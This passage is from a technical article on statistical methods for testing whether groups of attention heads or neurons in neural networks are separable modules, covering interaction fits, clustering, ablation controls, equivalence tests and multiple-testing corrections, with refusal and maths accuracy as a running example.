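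With this assumption, no special pattern of switches is needed. The researcher ablates random subsets, records the scores, and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The trees convert exactly into Fourier terms. Suppose one tree predicts a score of 50 if head 3 is off, 60 if head 3 is on and head 7 is off, and 80 if both are on. With z = +1 for on and −1 for off, this tree is

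60 + 10z₃ + 5z₇ + 5z₃z₇

The researcher adds up the terms from all the trees and keeps the largest. In the text and image tasks, about 200 terms were enough. ProxySPEX predicted the model's scores as well as SPEX did, using about a tenth as many runs.

Hierarchy matters because a tree is built one split at a time. The first split is on the component that makes the most difference alone, so the tree can easily miss an interaction between components that have no average effect individually. This happens, for example, when a behaviour appears only if exactly one of two heads is on. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in simulations with isolated interactions among five components.

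### Attention heads answering history questions

Butler and colleagues then applied ProxySPEX to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 231 high-school US history questions from MMLU, 120 for fitting and 111 for testing. They studied three groups of 96 heads separately, with each group covering three layers. For each group, they zeroed the outputs of 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the accuracy each time, which took about 2.5 hours.

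They used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep when pruning the group to 50%, 66% or 83% of its size. One baseline was LASSO, a regression that here gives each head a separate effect and pushes small effects to zero. The other was the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. The table shows its lead, but the paper doesn't specify over which baseline. The table also shows how the fit's "energy" (its squared Fourier coefficients) divides among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

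| Layers | Lead with 50 / 66 / 83% of heads kept | Single heads | Within-layer interactions | Across-layer interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11 / 2 / 4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 6 / 1 / 5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1 / 3 / 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

On 111 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.8 points, and each question is worth 0.9 points. The 11% lead is therefore fairly convincing, but most of the other leads could be due to chance. All nine comparisons use the same questions, so the nine successes are not independent.

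The growth of within-layer interactions, from 8% to 39%, is more relevant to modularity. When some heads in a layer were off, the researchers scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in the layer were on. If the heads' contributions were otherwise additive, this scaling would put only about 3% of the energy into within-layer interactions in each of the three groups, so it cannot explain the increase. Using accuracy as the measurement scale may matter more, because accuracy has a ceiling and the previous section showed that a ceiling can create interactions.

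### Turning the output into a modularity test

To test a claimed division into groups A and B, a researcher can use the same kind of fit:

1. Fix the two groups using other data, and leave all remaining heads on.
2. Ablate random subsets of the heads in A and B, and record a score such as the log-odds margin for refusal.
3. Fit the trees, extract the Fourier terms and use them to estimate C, the crossing share defined in the previous section.
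4. Divide the same heads at random into groups of the same sizes, perhaps 1,000 times, and calculate C for each division.

The last step needs no new runs, because the same fitted terms can be used for every division. If A and B contain different numbers of heads from each layer, the random groups should match those numbers. Otherwise, C might be low only because heads in the same late layer interact most with each other.

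The published figures are enough for a rough version of this test, with each layer in a set of three treated as a group. Of the 4,560 pairs among 96 heads, 3,072 (67%) link different layers. If all interactions were pairwise, 67% of the interaction energy would, on average, cross between random groups of 32 heads. That gives an expected C of 13% for layers 1–3, 22% for layers 14–16 and 33% for layers 30–32. The actual figures are 12%, 10% and 10%. Dividing the heads by layer is therefore much better than dividing them at random in the last three layers, but hardly better in the first three.

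Yet C is almost the same in all three places. The comparison with random groups tests whether a boundary is well placed, while C measures how much the effect of changing one group depends on the other. Someone who plans to edit one group alone needs C to be low, not just lower than it is for random groups. They also need to check cross-effects directly, since a score can depend on both groups even if it is additive.

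Ablating fewer heads at a time causes less general damage, so *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* ran a second analysis that ablated only 8 random heads per run, down from 32 in the first. But ablating fewer heads also makes interactions harder to detect. If each head is ablated in 5% of runs, any given pair is ablated together in only about 12 of 5,000 runs.

### Why assuming sparsity favours separability

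An interaction missing from the fit adds nothing to the crossing terms, so a method that overlooks interactions tends to make groups look separable. In the extreme case, a regression with only single-head effects gives C = 0 for every division of every network.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used such a regression to find heads that matter for mathematics, coding and other abilities. They ablated random subsets of all the heads, treated interactions as noise, and needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a search that ablates heads individually. Ablating as few as five of the selected heads lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60% and largely spared unrelated tasks. They conclude that abilities are organised modularly. Their direct ablations are evidence that damage can be selective, but a regression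 without interaction terms cannot show that the groups of heads are additively separable. Unlike ablating single heads, ablating random subsets can reveal a head that has a backup, because the backup is sometimes ablated too.

A fit that allows interactions can still be badly wrong if it keeps only the largest terms. Suppose 96 heads form two groups of 48. Single-head effects account for 70% of the variance in the score, divided equally among the heads. The other 30% comes from interactions between the groups, divided equally among the 2,304 pairs with one head in each group. A fit with the 200 largest terms includes all 96 single-head effects but only 104 of the pairs. Those pairs account for 1.4% of the variance, so the estimate of C is 1.9% when the true value is 30%.

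The fit's predictions for new random ablations expose the error. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (s − ŝ)² ÷ Σ (s − s̄)²

where s is the actual score, ŝ the predicted score and s̄ the average. In this example R² is about 0.71. The missing 29% of the variance could all be crossing interactions, and here it is. In general, if g is the energy of the fitted crossing terms divided by the variance of the actual score, then

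C ≤ (√g + √(1 − R²))²

This bound allows for errors in the fitted coefficients as well as missing terms. Even with a seemingly good fit of R² = 0.9, C could be as high as 21% when g = 0.02. A report that two groups are separable should therefore give R² on new ablations. For the history questions, Butler and colleagues evaluate the fit by the accuracy of the pruned models, which does not measure how much of the interaction energy the trees missed.

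Assuming that interactions are low-order causes a similar problem when heads are redundant. If any one of ten heads is enough for refusal, the score has 1,023 non-constant Fourier terms of equal size, and 38% of their energy is in interactions among six or more heads. Randomly ablating half the model's heads would disable all ten in only about 5 of 5,000 runs, so even R² depends on whether the test data include such a case. A developer who suspected this kind of backup would have to deliberately ablate all ten heads together.

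A more direct test compares two fits on the same data, one free to use any terms and one that forbids crossing terms. Tsang and colleagues describe an older tree-based method, Additive Groves, that tests for interactions this way. If crossing terms improve predictions for new ablations, the groups interact. If they don't, the groups may still interact in ways the method can't detect. The researcher can check this by adding an artificial crossing interaction of known size to the scores and seeing whether the fit recovers it.

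Thies and colleagues try to correct the fit itself. They point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, estimates the difference from the errors that the trees leave:

model's interaction = trees' interaction + interaction in the errors

The equation is exact, but the last term is hard to estimate. For interactions of order k among n components, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. The correction is recommended for fewer than 30 components, or when the number of runs is far larger than n^(k−1). For medium-sized problems, it helped only with more than 10,000 runs, so 5,000 runs on 96 heads would probably be too few. ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but those tests were on model inputs, not attention heads.

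Bin Yu, who helped develop SPEX and ProxySPEX, is also cautious about the evidence for them. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) judge that SPEX partly meets three of their five standards for trustworthy interpretation and does not address the other two. They note that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

### Searches for safety heads

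No published study appears to have used SPEX or ProxySPEX to test whether refusal is separable. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier search for safety-related heads that starts from a score for each head:

Ships = average over harmful prompts of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal with the head off))

A companion algorithm, Sahara, builds a group by repeatedly adding the head that raises the total score most. Two heads that back each other up both score zero, so their scores give the search no basis for selecting either.

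If the first token of a response is enough to tell refusal from compliance, a researcher can test for such interactions by calculating the log-odds margin at that token, without generating the rest. For 120 short prompts and 96 heads, 5,000 random ablations should then take a few hours on one graphics processor, about as long as for the history questions.

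## Grouping components by how they are connected

The tests described so far start from groups that someone has already chosen. A researcher who has no candidate groups can look for them in the network's weights without running the network. The researcher treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as links, and divides it so that most of the connection strength lies inside the groups. The researcher then checks whether the division is better than chance would produce.

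### Scoring a division

One score for a division is Q, defined in the first section. Another is the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of connections leaving the group ÷ total strength of connections at the group's neurons), summed over groups

A connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight. A connection inside a group counts twice in the total, once for each end. A lower n-cut means the groups are more clearly separated.

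Suppose a network has inputs x and y, hidden neurons u and v, and outputs p and q. The connections x–u, y–v, u–p and v–q have strength 3, x–v and y–u have strength 1, and u–q and v–p have strength 0. If the groups are {x, u, p} and {y, v, q}, the connections between them have a total strength of 2. Adding up the connection strengths at each neuron in a group gives 6 + 6 + 2 = 14, because each connection inside the group is counted at both ends. The n-cut is 2/14 + 2/14 = 0.29. Q is the share of strength inside the groups minus the share expected by chance, 12/14 − 1/2 = 0.36.

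The null model is a network with the same connection strengths in each layer, randomly rearranged. There are 36 such arrangements. In six of them, the best division into two groups also has an n-cut of 0.29, and in none is it lower. The p-value is therefore 6/36, or 0.17, so this network is not clearly more clustered than its shuffled versions, even though its scores look good.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied this comparison to trained image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They divided each network into 12 groups and usually compared it with 50 shuffled copies. Small fully connected networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were typically more clustered than their copies. So were six large classifiers, each compared with 100 copies. A mid-sized network trained on small photographs was typically not more clustered than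 its copies, except with certain combinations of dropout and pruning. Some networks had an n-cut near zero only because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks, since an n-cut that is low for this reason isn't evidence about most of the network.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from this project, compared each network with 320 shuffled copies of itself. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more modular than all its copies, but only one in ten networks trained on small photographs was. A network can pass this test and still have strong connections between its groups, and the paper describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

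### A map of attention heads

In a transformer, any head can affect any head in a later layer through the residual stream, so a researcher first has to measure how strongly each pair is connected. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does this with a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that determines what the earlier component writes to the stream, R is the matrix through which the later component reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction.

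If one side's directions are rotated at random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. For two neurons this follows because the squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. In GPT-2 small, with d = 768, chance is about 0.0013. Each pair then gets a z-score:

z = (C² − 1/d) ÷ (standard deviation of C² under random rotation)

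A head's output can enter a later head's queries or keys, which determine the positions the later head attends to, or its values, which determine what it copies from those positions. For keys, 55% of GPT-2's head pairs had a z-score of at least 2 relative to random rotations, and 34% had one of −2 or less. In an untrained model, each figure was 2%. Since 89% of GPT-2's pairs differ from chance by this measure, a random rotation is too weak a null model for choosing which heads to link.

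Wang instead looked for connections that were unusually strong for their type and the number of layers they spanned. Wang selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, holding the false discovery rate to 5%. The Louvain algorithm, which repeatedly moves and merges nodes to raise Q, then divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities. Q was 0.283, and it stayed between 0.264 and 0.285 with other random seeds.

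Louvain also finds communities in random graphs, and Wang does not compare Q with its value in shuffled graphs. The highest Q for a random graph with N nodes and a share p of all pairs linked is roughly 0.97√((1 − p)/(pN)), which is about 0.28 for 133 heads and 717 linked pairs. This approximation ignores the links' weights and the fact that heads in the same layer cannot be linked, but it suggests that Wang's Q of 0.283 is little or no evidence of real communities.

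The contents of the communities are more informative. GPT-2's five main induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, all fell into one community of 30 heads, and they stayed together with every random seed. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would all land in the same community about once in 440 tries.

### Ablating a community

Wang tested this community on prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, so the improvement measures its in-context copying. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the improvement. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

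The controls look quite different in some of the other models. In the next table, layer-matched controls have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and size-matched controls come from anywhere outside it. Each column gives the median of five sets. The GPT-2 controls are new draws, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Heads in community | Copying destroyed (%) | Layer-matched control (%) | Size-matched control (%) |
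|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

In GPT-Neo, ablating almost any 32 heads ruins copying, so the result is not evidence about the community, and Wang does not count it as such. In Pythia 2.8B, the community fills more than half of many layers, so 222 of the 443 heads in the layer-matched controls had to come from the community itself. Ablating those controls destroyed 90.5% of copying. The size-matched controls avoided this overlap by removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, about three-quarters, and copying fell by only 2.9%. The community therefore contains most of what copying needs, but it includes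 43% of the model's heads, so it is a very coarse candidate for a module.

Parts of the GPT-2 small community interact strongly. Ablating one head, which carries information about the previous token, destroyed 1.9% of copying. Ablating the 24 other heads that are not induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of 15.4%, so each part may compensate when the other is removed. The controls also varied more here. Ablating one random set matched to the 24 heads destroyed 36.1%, more than ablating the 24 heads themselves. Five controls are too few to show how often a random set does more damage than the group it is matched to. If the comparison uses ranks alone, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, even for a group that does more damage than all five controls.

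These experiments fill in only part of one row of the matrix of effects. Ablating the community also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.7 in GPT-2 small and over 100 in GPT-2 large. Some increase is expected because copying helps predict ordinary text, but Wang did not test whether other specific abilities survived. Wang also did not ablate the other four communities, so the experiments do not show a double dissociation.

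### What wiring shows about function

Wang points out that the map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses on a given input. Even a complete record of the connections in use would not be enough to determine what each group does.

Grouping components by their connections can miss a real separation. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on a logical task with four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. They measured the connection between an input and an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products. Paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, although the deeper networks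 also solved the task perfectly. The unwanted signals presumably cancelled out, as in the six-neuron example in the first section, and a measure based on absolute weights cannot detect this.

Repeatedly removing the weakest connections and retraining made the separation visible. But retraining changes the network, so this procedure reveals more about the structure of the task than about the structure of the original network.

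Components can also form clusters in the wiring without having separate functions. In the two-digit networks from the first section, Béna and Goodman found that the halves specialised little unless very few connections joined them. In their 2025 follow-up, specialisation was also weaker when the two digits were correlated, since knowing one then helped to identify the other, and when both halves received both digits. With shared inputs, the halves specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. They also found that specialisation changed from one time step to the next while the wiring stayed the same.

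Another approach is to group neurons by what they do, but this requires choosing between what activates a neuron and what it affects. Suppose two neurons both respond to violent words, but one promotes refusal and the other influences the choice of topic. Grouping by inputs would put them together, while grouping by effects would separate them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in 249 small networks trained to recognise digits. Their "upstream" measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and their "downstream" measures compared how neurons affect the output or the error. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar clusters, but upstream and downstream clusters agreed little with each other. The downstream clusters are more relevant to claims about ablation, though much of their structure was already present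 in untrained networks.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q sharply, because it made the neurons within each cluster behave almost identically. This may explain why dropout had a similar effect in Filan and colleagues' experiments. Such redundancy makes a network look more modular without giving its clusters more distinct functions.

### Networks trained to be modular

Developers can make wiring a better guide to function by penalising long connections during training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with networks that move an agent around a small grid. They gave every neuron a position and added this penalty to the training objective:

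penalty = λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ| + 1), summed over connections

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, dₛ adjusts how much distance matters, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. During training, neurons could also swap places within their layer if this lowered the penalty.

The networks split into groups that each handled movement along one axis. The standard Louvain algorithm often cut these groups into pieces, so the researchers merged neighbouring pieces when merging made the groups more isolated and more similar to clusters based on the neurons' activity.

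They then disabled individual groups by setting every parameter in the group to −50. In one network this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one group cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. Such an extreme value could disturb the rest of a less separated network, so repeating the ablation with average values would be a useful check.

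At the penalty where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate fell by 0.8% in one environment and by 11.4% and 12.5% in the other two. These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and we can't tell from this experiment how much a language model's performance would fall.

### Using clusters as candidates

Heads can also be clustered by whether they are active together. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded how sharply each head focused its attention on 2,000 prompts, clustered heads that tended to focus at the same time, and ablated one cluster per test. In all four tests, on two language models with a billion parameters each, ablating the cluster did more damage than ablating five random sets of heads did on average. The evidence is stronger in some tests than in others. In one, ablating 10 heads lowered accuracy on ordinary text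 from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating the random sets slightly improved the model's predictions. In another, the model got only 1% of answers right before any ablation, so there was little ability for ablation to remove.

The fifth test used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Xu sorted the prompts by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately for each set of prompts. For one set, the clusters matched known types of head better than clusters from any of ten random sortings did, scoring 3.05 standard deviations above the random average. But the heads in the most isolated cluster were not helping the model on those prompts. Ablating all 22 of them improved its predictions, and the improvement was even larger on the other prompts.

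Clusters are therefore candidates for the ablation tests in the earlier sections, and they cannot replace those tests. Unlike choosing groups by their effects, finding clusters from the weights alone uses no refusal or maths scores, so all the prompts are still available for testing. But if a researcher ablates every cluster and reports only the one whose ablation harms refusal most selectively, they need a second set of prompts to test that cluster, as in any other search.

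## Error rates and how to support a claim of independence

A claim that two groups are independent implies the absence of a cross-effect, an interaction or both. In an ordinary hypothesis test, that absence is the null hypothesis, which researchers reject only if the data contradict it. The less data they collect, the less likely they are to reject the claim.

Suppose ablating the refusal group truly lowers maths accuracy by 4 points, because it turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. A researcher checks for this drop with 50 questions and the coin-toss test from the first section. The p-value can't fall below 0.05 unless at least six answers change, so the test misses the drop more than 97% of the time. Researchers who treat "not significant" as "no effect" could use a test this small to claim modules in almost any network.

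### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a margin m fixed in advance, and the researcher has to reject it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of machine translation, states the hypotheses for the usual version, two one-sided tests:

H₀: |effect| ≥ m, against H₁: |effect| < m

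One test checks whether the data rule out a drop of m or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise of m or more. Both must succeed at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval lying entirely between −m and +m.

If the model answers the same n questions before and after the ablation, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 × √((f − d²)/n)

where d is the net drop and f is the share of answers that flip in either direction. Suppose ablating the refusal group lowers maths accuracy by 0.5 points, 4% of the answers flip, and the margin is 2 points.

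| Questions | Correct answers lost / gained | Standard error (points) | 90% interval for the drop | Equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 / 7 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Not shown |
| 1,600 | 36 / 28 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | Shown |

Neither drop is significantly different from zero. With 400 questions, the data are consistent with both no drop and a drop just over the limit, so they don't show whether the true drops are within it.

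An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. In the first section's example with 20,000 prompts, a 1-point drop in refusal had a p-value below one in a trillion, but its 90% interval was 0.8 to 1.2 points, well inside a 2-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a real example. All 12 models tested scored equivalently in the two languages within a 10-point margin, although four showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

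The verdict can depend on the margin, as with the MMLU scores in the second section. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route tokens to experts. Five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten were at 0.03. A report should therefore give the interval as well as the verdict, so that readers can apply a stricter margin if they need one.

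### How many questions are enough

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test when the true effect is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f ÷ m)²

For 4% flips and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 619 questions, but the chance of showing equivalence with that many is about 60%, not the intended 80%. The formula allows for random error in only one direction, although it can push the estimate towards either limit. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and gives 857 questions. A true drop of 0.5 points raises the number to about 1,120, and a true drop of 1 point raises it to about 2,470.

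The number of questions needed depends on how many answers flip, not on how hard the questions are. If the intact and ablated models answered different questions, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 would replace f at 80% accuracy, and the researcher would need eight times as many questions in each condition.

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. In 71% of them, the data showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. Compression differs from ablation, but the statistical question is the same, and ordinary sample sizes usually seem too small to answer it.

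In 145 of these comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, yet in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. An ablation can likewise leave accuracy unchanged by spoiling as many answers as it corrects. If maths didn't depend on the refusal group, and the model always gave its most likely answer, removing the group would not flip any answers. Any report of a small cross-effect should therefore give the flip rate alongside the net drop in accuracy.

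### What the random groups have in common

Earlier sections compared a tested group with random ones. A permutation test turns this comparison into a p-value:

p = (b + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of random groups and b is the number that do at least as much damage as the tested group. The added 1 accounts for the tested group itself, so p is never zero. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared ablated directions with 500 random ones from the same layer, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.002. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested sets of neurons assigned to 16 constructs, each against 320 random sets of the same size. By the end of training, eight of the 16 did more damage than every random set. Their p-value of 1/321 is just below 0.05/16, the Bonferroni threshold for 16 tests, so none of the eight could have passed that correction with slightly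 fewer random sets.

A few of the random sets did enormous damage because they included neurons that much of the model depends on. The variation in damage between sets kept growing as the researchers drew more of them. In such a case, reporting how many standard deviations a group's damage lies above the random average is unreliable, and it is safer to count how many random sets did less damage than the group.

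The random groups also determine what a positive result means:

| The random groups match the tested group in | If the tested group does more damage, the reason may still be that |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons | It lies in more sensitive layers |
| Number of neurons in each layer | Its neurons are more active |
| Number in each layer and average activation | Its neurons' outputs point the same way and add up |
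| Size and place of the change to the residual stream | The network uses what the group computes |

*Decodable But Not Detachable* matches its control neurons to the selected neurons only in number. It also finds that neurons specific to Spanish and Chinese lie mostly in the final layers, so part of the extra damage from ablating them could be due to their location. Comparing against random units can greatly reduce the apparent effect. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), replacing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule with average values lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

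The last row of the table describes the strictest comparison. Kousar and Zia (2026) used it in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* to test image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which also pass information between positions. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector to the residual stream. For comparison, Kousar and Zia shuffled the numbers in that vector and added the result at the same place. The shuffled vector is equally large but no longer has the original's relation to what the block computed.

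In the smallest model, ablating one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over 12 blocks, the difference between the two drops had a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016 points, inside a margin of 0.10. Most of the damage there came from disturbing the stream at a sensitive place. The test can detect a difference, since in DeiT-Small, an ordinary image transformer, the real and shuffled drops differed by up to 8.7 points in a single layer.

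This study's margin of 0.10 points is easy to meet when the total damage is only 0.34. As a share of the damage, the difference was about as large in this model (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), a transformer whose blocks do five times as much damage. Averages can also hide effects with opposite signs. Eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks differed significantly from their shuffled versions, by up to 1.25 points, but the average difference was only 0.07 because six did more damage than the shuffled vectors and two did less. For the same reason, an average cross-effect near zero between modules is weak evidence that each cross-effect is near zero.

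One random shuffle is not enough either. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than its shuffled version. With ten, the difference was 0.32 points.

A permutation test also has the problem described at the start. If ablating the refusal group harms maths no more than ablating most random groups does, the comparison may be too noisy to detect a difference. To claim that the group does no special harm, a researcher should show that the interval for the damage it causes minus the average damage from random groups lies within the margin.

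### Why interactions need more data

The effect of one ablation is a difference between two scores, while an interaction combines four. If each score comes from n separate prompts and has variance σ²/n, then

variance of a single effect = 2σ²/n

variance of an interaction = 4σ²/n

Measuring an interaction half as large as the single effect, with the same relative precision, takes eight times as many prompts in each condition. It also takes twice as many conditions, so the experiment needs sixteen times as many runs.

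Running the same prompts in all four conditions means that far fewer prompts are needed. The researcher calculates the interaction for each prompt and averages the results. A prompt that the model answers correctly in every condition contributes 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and a prompt that it always gets wrong also contributes 0. Suppose accuracy stays close to 80% in all conditions, and the interaction is +1 or −1 on 6% of the prompts and 0 on the rest. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points if each condition used its own 1,600 prompts. With separate prompts, the 90% interval would extend 3.3 points either way, which is too wide to fit inside a 2-point margin.

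This requires saving the result for each prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long reasoning in language models, kept the outcomes of 5,000 problems in each condition but did not link them across conditions. Its claim of equivalence is based on averages from three runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and, where possible, analysing next-token probabilities, which removes the noise from sampling an answer. For refusal, using the log-odds margin removes this noise.

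The choice of null model also affects tests for interactions. Kousar and Zia tested all 66 pairs of blocks in their smallest model and found nine significant interactions, all between blocks of the same type. In the four strongest pairs, the loss from ablating both blocks was 0.49 to 2.16 points greater than the sum of the separate losses. This excess almost vanished when they shuffled the two blocks' vectors independently. That could be because the interactions depend on what the blocks compute, or because independent shuffling points the vectors in unrelated directions, while the real ones may point the same way and add up. When they shuffled both vectors in the same order, which preserves this alignment, the shuffled pairs had an excess of 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only one real pair still had a significantly larger excess than its null model.

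### What counts as one observation

The formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 1,600 maths questions in the equivalence example are 400 questions in four wordings each. If all four wordings of a question always flip together, they provide no more information than one, and the correct interval is the one for 400 questions, which is too wide to show equivalence.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions. A researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings of each question together, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the effect varies. The same paper cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 0.5 points that is 50% too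 small should be 1.0, and that change is the whole difference between the two rows of the equivalence table.

Testing more prompts makes a conclusion about one network more certain, but not a conclusion about how training organises networks. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports significantly different losses for two training runs that differed only in their random seed. A test based on prompts can therefore find a real difference between two networks that their design did not cause. To claim that a training method produces separate modules, a researcher has to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. Kousar and Zia could not do this because only one trained version of each model size is public.

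For claims about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) follows this rule in an equivalence test of two kinds of probe, averaging over seeds within each of ten models and calculating the standard error from the ten averages. Han and colleagues drew their error bars from 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, but only 46 tasks make up these pairs and each appears in 90 of them, so the pairs are not independent. The agreement among their six models is better evidence that the pattern is general, although the six belong to only four families. A developer who wants to edit one model needs enough independent prompts of the kind its users will send, but doesn't need to replicate the result in other models.

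### Many tests at once

Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of attention heads. If none of them interacted and a researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, about 26,000 would appear to interact. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For these pairs, the smallest p-value would have to be below one in ten million.

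It is often more useful to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. With a limit of q = 0.1, a list of 1,000 interactions may contain about 100 false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the k findings with the smallest p-values.

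Suppose we test ten cross-effects. Four have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.035 and 0.038, and the other six have p-values above 0.1. With q = 0.1, the first four Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The fourth p-value is below its limit, so the procedure reports all four effects, even though the third p-value is above its limit. Holm's method at the 0.05 level would report only the first.

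The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent, which is doubtful for pairs that share a head. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version drops this assumption but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 13.7 for 523,776 pairs. Permutation tests also limit how small the p-values can be. With 500 random comparisons per pair, Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.1 would report nothing unless at least 10,455 pairs beat all of their comparisons.

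Both methods limit false reports of interactions, but the main risk in claiming independence is that the search missed an interaction. A strict correction misses more of them, so it makes a network look more modular. To support a claim that every one of ten cross-effects is below 2 points, a researcher should run an equivalence test on each and make the claim only if all ten succeed. These tests need no correction, because the claim fails if even one test does, but they do need more data. If each test has a 91% chance of success, as with 1,600 questions and a true drop of 0.5 points, and the tests are independent, all ten succeed only 40% of the time. A researcher who instead reports only the few pairs that pass has to correct for the number of pairs tested.

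### Knockoffs

Valid p-values are hard to obtain when a complicated model produces the scores. Knockoffs avoid them by adding a decoy for every variable. The decoys must meet two conditions: swapping any variable with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all variables and decoys unchanged, and the decoys carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables provide. The researcher fits a model to both and calculates, for each variable j,

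Wⱼ = importance of variable j − importance of its decoy

An irrelevant variable is equally likely to beat its decoy or lose to it. The number of large losses therefore estimates how many of the large wins are false. The method reports all variables with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) ÷ (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, 40 wins and 3 losses beyond t give 4/40 = 0.1.

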